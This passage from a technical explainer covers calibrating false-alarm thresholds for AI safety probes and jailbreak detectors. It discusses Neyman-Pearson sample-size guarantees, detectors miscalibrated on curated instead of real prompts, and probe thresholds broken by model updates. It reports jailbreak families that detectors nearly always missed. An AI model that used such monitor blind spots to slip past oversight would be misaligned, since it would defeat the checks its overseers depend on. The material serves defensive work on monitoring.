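where s(x) is the score of case x and Q₁₋α is the score below which a share 1 − α of the cases fall. With 1,000 harmless pictures and a budget of 1 per cent, the threshold is at about the tenth-highest score. The procedure uses no base rates, costs or positive examples, so it suits zero-shot probes. It also says nothing about the hit rate, and a probe with no sensitivity can meet its budget perfectly.

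Examples of harm can also become outdated. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, note that new attacks and kinds of harm keep appearing that no labelled set contains. They built detectors from safe data alone, which flag text with unusual activations. One of these had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.94 on six language models, while a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples had 0.97 to 0.99. Detectors built without examples of harm therefore seem to detect it less well, at least when the harms in the test resemble those in the probe's training data.

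A threshold chosen this way is only an estimate. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each. Half the cases were negative, and the scores came from two normal curves with a d′ of 2. In each dataset they chose the lowest threshold that gave at most 5 per cent false alarms. About half of these thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. Cross-validation, which involved splitting the negatives into five groups and averaging the rates, didn't help.

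### A threshold with a guarantee

A stricter threshold can keep the true rate of false alarms within the budget with high confidence. Let q be the score that exactly 5 per cent of all harmless cases would exceed. Any threshold at or above q meets a 5 per cent budget.

Suppose the developer scores n harmless cases and uses the highest score as the threshold. This threshold is too low only if all n scores are below q. Each score has a 95 per cent chance of being below q, so if the cases are independent, the chance that the threshold is too low is 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1 per cent for 58 cases and 4.8 per cent for 59. The developer therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the budget.

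For any budget α and permitted chance of failure δ, the condition (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

which is the minimum stated in *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018). It rises quickly as the budget shrinks.

| False-alarm budget | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With more cases, the developer doesn't have to use the very highest score. A threshold at the r-th highest score fails only if fewer than r of the n scores are above q. The chance of this is

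Σ C(n, j) · αʲ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to r − 1

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. Tong and colleagues pick the lowest threshold for which this chance is at most δ.

With 1,000 harmless cases and a 1 per cent budget, the rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. The actual false-alarm rate then averages about 0.5 per cent, so the guarantee leaves about half the budget unused. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.95, the hit rate on the Gaussian benchmark falls from 50 to 40 per cent. With 10,000 harmless cases, the average false-alarm rate is about 0.84 per cent and the hit rate about 48 per cent, so a larger calibration set improves detection even though it contains no positives.

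Tong and colleagues split their negatives, using half to train the detector and half to set its threshold, because scores on the training cases would be misleadingly low. A zero-shot, text-prompted probe leaves all the negatives available for setting the threshold, provided it wasn't trained or chosen on them.

The guarantee requires independent cases. Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten cases, which is why Gao had too few cases to set a threshold in the browser test. The guarantee also covers only one threshold, whereas a filter like Stable Diffusion's has 17. To be 95 per cent confident that all 17 meet a 5 per cent budget, a developer should allow each a failure chance of 0.05/17, which raises the minimum from 59 to 114 cases. This keeps each concept within its own budget, but the combined filter can still exceed 5 per cent.

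Tied scores also matter, because the guarantee requires the software to flag only scores strictly above the threshold. If a direct question returns danger ratings from 0 to 10 and the certified threshold is 10, the detector can't flag anything until the developer switches to a finer score.

### Curated prompts and real users

The most demanding assumption is that the calibration cases come from the same population as the cases in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails. In November 2026, they ran each of five jailbreak detectors on four chat models with 12 families of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Four of the detectors read a model's internal state, and the fifth measured only how unusual the text was.

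They first set thresholds for a 5 per cent budget on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and measured false alarms on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real users. They then set new thresholds on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts and measured the average hit rate over the 12 families. The table gives the range over the four models.

| Detector | F on real prompts with the curated threshold | H after recalibration, 5% budget | H after recalibration, 1% budget |
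|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 55–74% | 13–37% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 40–71% | 19–42% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 35–70% | 18–22% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 9–53% | 1–27% |
| Unusual text | 12.2–17.4% | 12–25% | 9–17% |

MTK compares each prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. Its false-alarm rate was 2.3 to 5.4 times the budget. If the distribution of harmless scores kept its shape, the scores rose by 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations. On WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, the false-alarm rate was above 5 per cent in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

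Some excess is normal with only 200 calibration prompts, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9 per cent. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms than the Dolly thresholds, so the main problem was the kind of prompt. Dolly prompts scored lower than real ones. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because their harmless reference data included other Dolly prompts.

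Recalibrating on real prompts reduced MTK's false-alarm rate to between 3.2 and 5.4 per cent, but it also lowered the average hit rate, for example from 96.5 to 57.0 per cent on Llama-2. Much of MTK's earlier success had come from a threshold that was too low.

The detectors also missed some families of harmful prompts almost completely. With Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on one family of prompts that add extra text to a request, but it caught only 0.2 per cent of them at the new threshold, whereas the Gaussian benchmark predicts about 55 per cent. With Llama-2, it caught 11.4 per cent of the same family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4 per cent, and all of it when the false-alarm rate rose to 7.6 per cent. The scores in this family were apparently so close together that most fell just below the threshold. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one family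 of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a hit rate below 20 per cent.

Tehabsim and colleagues repaired some of these gaps by changing MTK's reference prompts. With Llama-3, they replaced 200 of the malicious references with ones resembling the missed family and set a new threshold. The hit rate for that family rose from 0.2 to 100 per cent, but the average hit rate for the other 11 families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 per cent. With Mistral, the same change lowered the hit rate for the targeted family, and the average for the other families fell from 47 to under 10 per cent.

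If a developer rewrites the contrasting sentence pairs behind a text-prompted probe to catch one kind of request, the probe may become worse at catching another. After each rewrite, the developer should set a new threshold and measure the hit rate separately for each kind of request, because an average would not show which kind the probe misses.

Real prompts aren't a perfect calibration set either, because some of them are harmful. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the sample is harmful and scores above everything else. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of the sample then flags only about 0.5 per cent of the harmless prompts, so it is set too high and the probe misses harmful prompts it could have caught. Labelling the highest-scoring prompts by hand would remove most of this error, since only prompts near or above the threshold affect its position.

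### When the model changes

A threshold can also stop working when the prompts stay the same but the developer updates the model. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes on labelled prompts to detect harmful requests, and set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a newer version and kept the probe and threshold. They tested 16 updates of open models, two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 cases.

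The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell by at least half in one, and changed less in the other seven. The table shows some of the updates.

| Update | Change in F | H | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | × 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | × 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | × 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
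| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | × 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. (The factor of 17.4 is larger than the ratio of these averages because Shire and Kim calculated a factor for each of many random splits of the data and averaged them.) The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and it changed no more than that in any other case. The d′ calculated from the rates fell from 2.06 to 1.84 and c fell from +1.29 to +0.11, so the update mainly moved the scores relative to the threshold.

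In the last row, the probe failed in the opposite way. It became much stricter and missed most of the harmful prompts, although its AUROC hardly changed. A developer who checked only the AUROC would have noticed neither problem. Under one published rule, a probe is out of date when its AUROC drops by 0.05 or falls below 0.70. Shire and Kim applied this rule to the 18 cases, and it flagged none of them.

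False alarms can rise even more on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. After the Mistral update in the first row, a middle-layer probe flagged 48 per cent of a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, up from 5.3 per cent.

Eight of the ten increases came from the first half of the study, where most updates turned a base model into an assistant. The second half covered mostly updates to existing assistants, and only two of its nine cases had an increase this large. The two halves also formatted the prompts differently, so we can't tell whether the type of update or the prompt format explains the difference. The models had at most 9 billion parameters.

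**The mean-and-spread model.** Shire and Kim explain most of the changes by how the update shifts and stretches the scores of harmless prompts. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of these scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the values afterwards. The model converts each old score s into

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many converted scores reach the old threshold. Suppose the scores are normal and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 1 per cent false alarms. If the update raises the mean by half a standard deviation, the rate becomes 3.4 per cent. If it also makes the spread 1.2 times as wide, the rate becomes 6.4 per cent.

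Before seeing the results of the second half, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction that the model would usually come close to the real change. Its estimate was within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5 per cent of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73.0 per cent for a version with only the shift. In the 22 combinations where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the figures were 77 and 41 per cent, so the change in spread matters. The model needs scores from after the update, so it can explain a change but can't predict one.

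**The label-free check.** The same idea gives a quick test after an update. The developer runs the stored calibration prompts through the new model, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and compares the estimated false-alarm rates at the old threshold T:

G = Φ((μ₁ − T)/σ₁) / Φ((μ₀ − T)/σ₀)

The threshold probably needs resetting if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. G is 6.4 in the normal example above. On 156 combinations of update and layer from the first half, the check flagged 91.8 per cent of those in which the real rate had doubled or halved, and 10.2 per cent of the others. The AUROC rule flagged 1.9 per cent of the combinations in which the real rate had doubled or halved.

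Counting how many stored prompts reach the threshold before and after the update worked about as well, flagging 93.6 per cent of the damaged combinations and 11.4 per cent of the others. A statistical test for any difference between the old and new scores flagged 96.6 per cent of the damaged combinations but also 45.7 per cent of the others, because many changes in the score distribution hardly affect the share above the threshold.

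**Resetting the threshold.** If the false-alarm rate has changed, the developer can reset the threshold so that 1 per cent of the stored harmless prompts' new scores fall above it. In the nine cases from the first half, this brought the average rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. It requires running 1,000 prompts through the model once and needs no new labels, but the developer must have kept the prompts themselves and not just their old scores.

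Resetting the threshold can't restore lost sensitivity. After the Mistral update in the first row, the probe with a reset threshold found 35.1 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6 per cent before the update. Shire and Kim also tried converting the new model's activations back into the old model's space, which kept the AUROC high. But the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases with one kind of conversion and in six of the nine with another, so a developer who uses this method still has to check the rate.

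Their reset uses a plain quantile, so the true false-alarm rate may be somewhat above the target. They note that the guarantee of Tong and colleagues could apply to the reset if the stored prompts came from the population the probe is used on. Old prompts may no longer represent current users, so it makes sense to replace some of them regularly.

Shire and Kim trained their probes on labels, but the same problem should affect a direction built from text, because its scores also come from the model's activations. Rebuilding the direction from the same sentences after an update takes little compute, but the rebuilt probe needs a new threshold too. Changes to an image generator's activations don't affect a CLIP probe that scores its images, as long as CLIP stays the same. But the scores for harmless images can still shift if the updated generator makes different kinds of pictures.

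Between updates, the share of all cases that the probe flags is a useful warning sign when the concept is rare. This share is πH + (1 − π)F, where π is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, hits add at most 0.01 percentage points, so the share is almost equal to the false-alarm rate, and it can be measured without labels. If it rises from 1 to 2 per cent, either the harmless cases have changed or, assuming a hit rate of 50 per cent, about 2 per cent of requests have become harmful. Checking a hundred flagged cases by hand would show which, because about half of them would be harmful if harmful requests had caused the rise.
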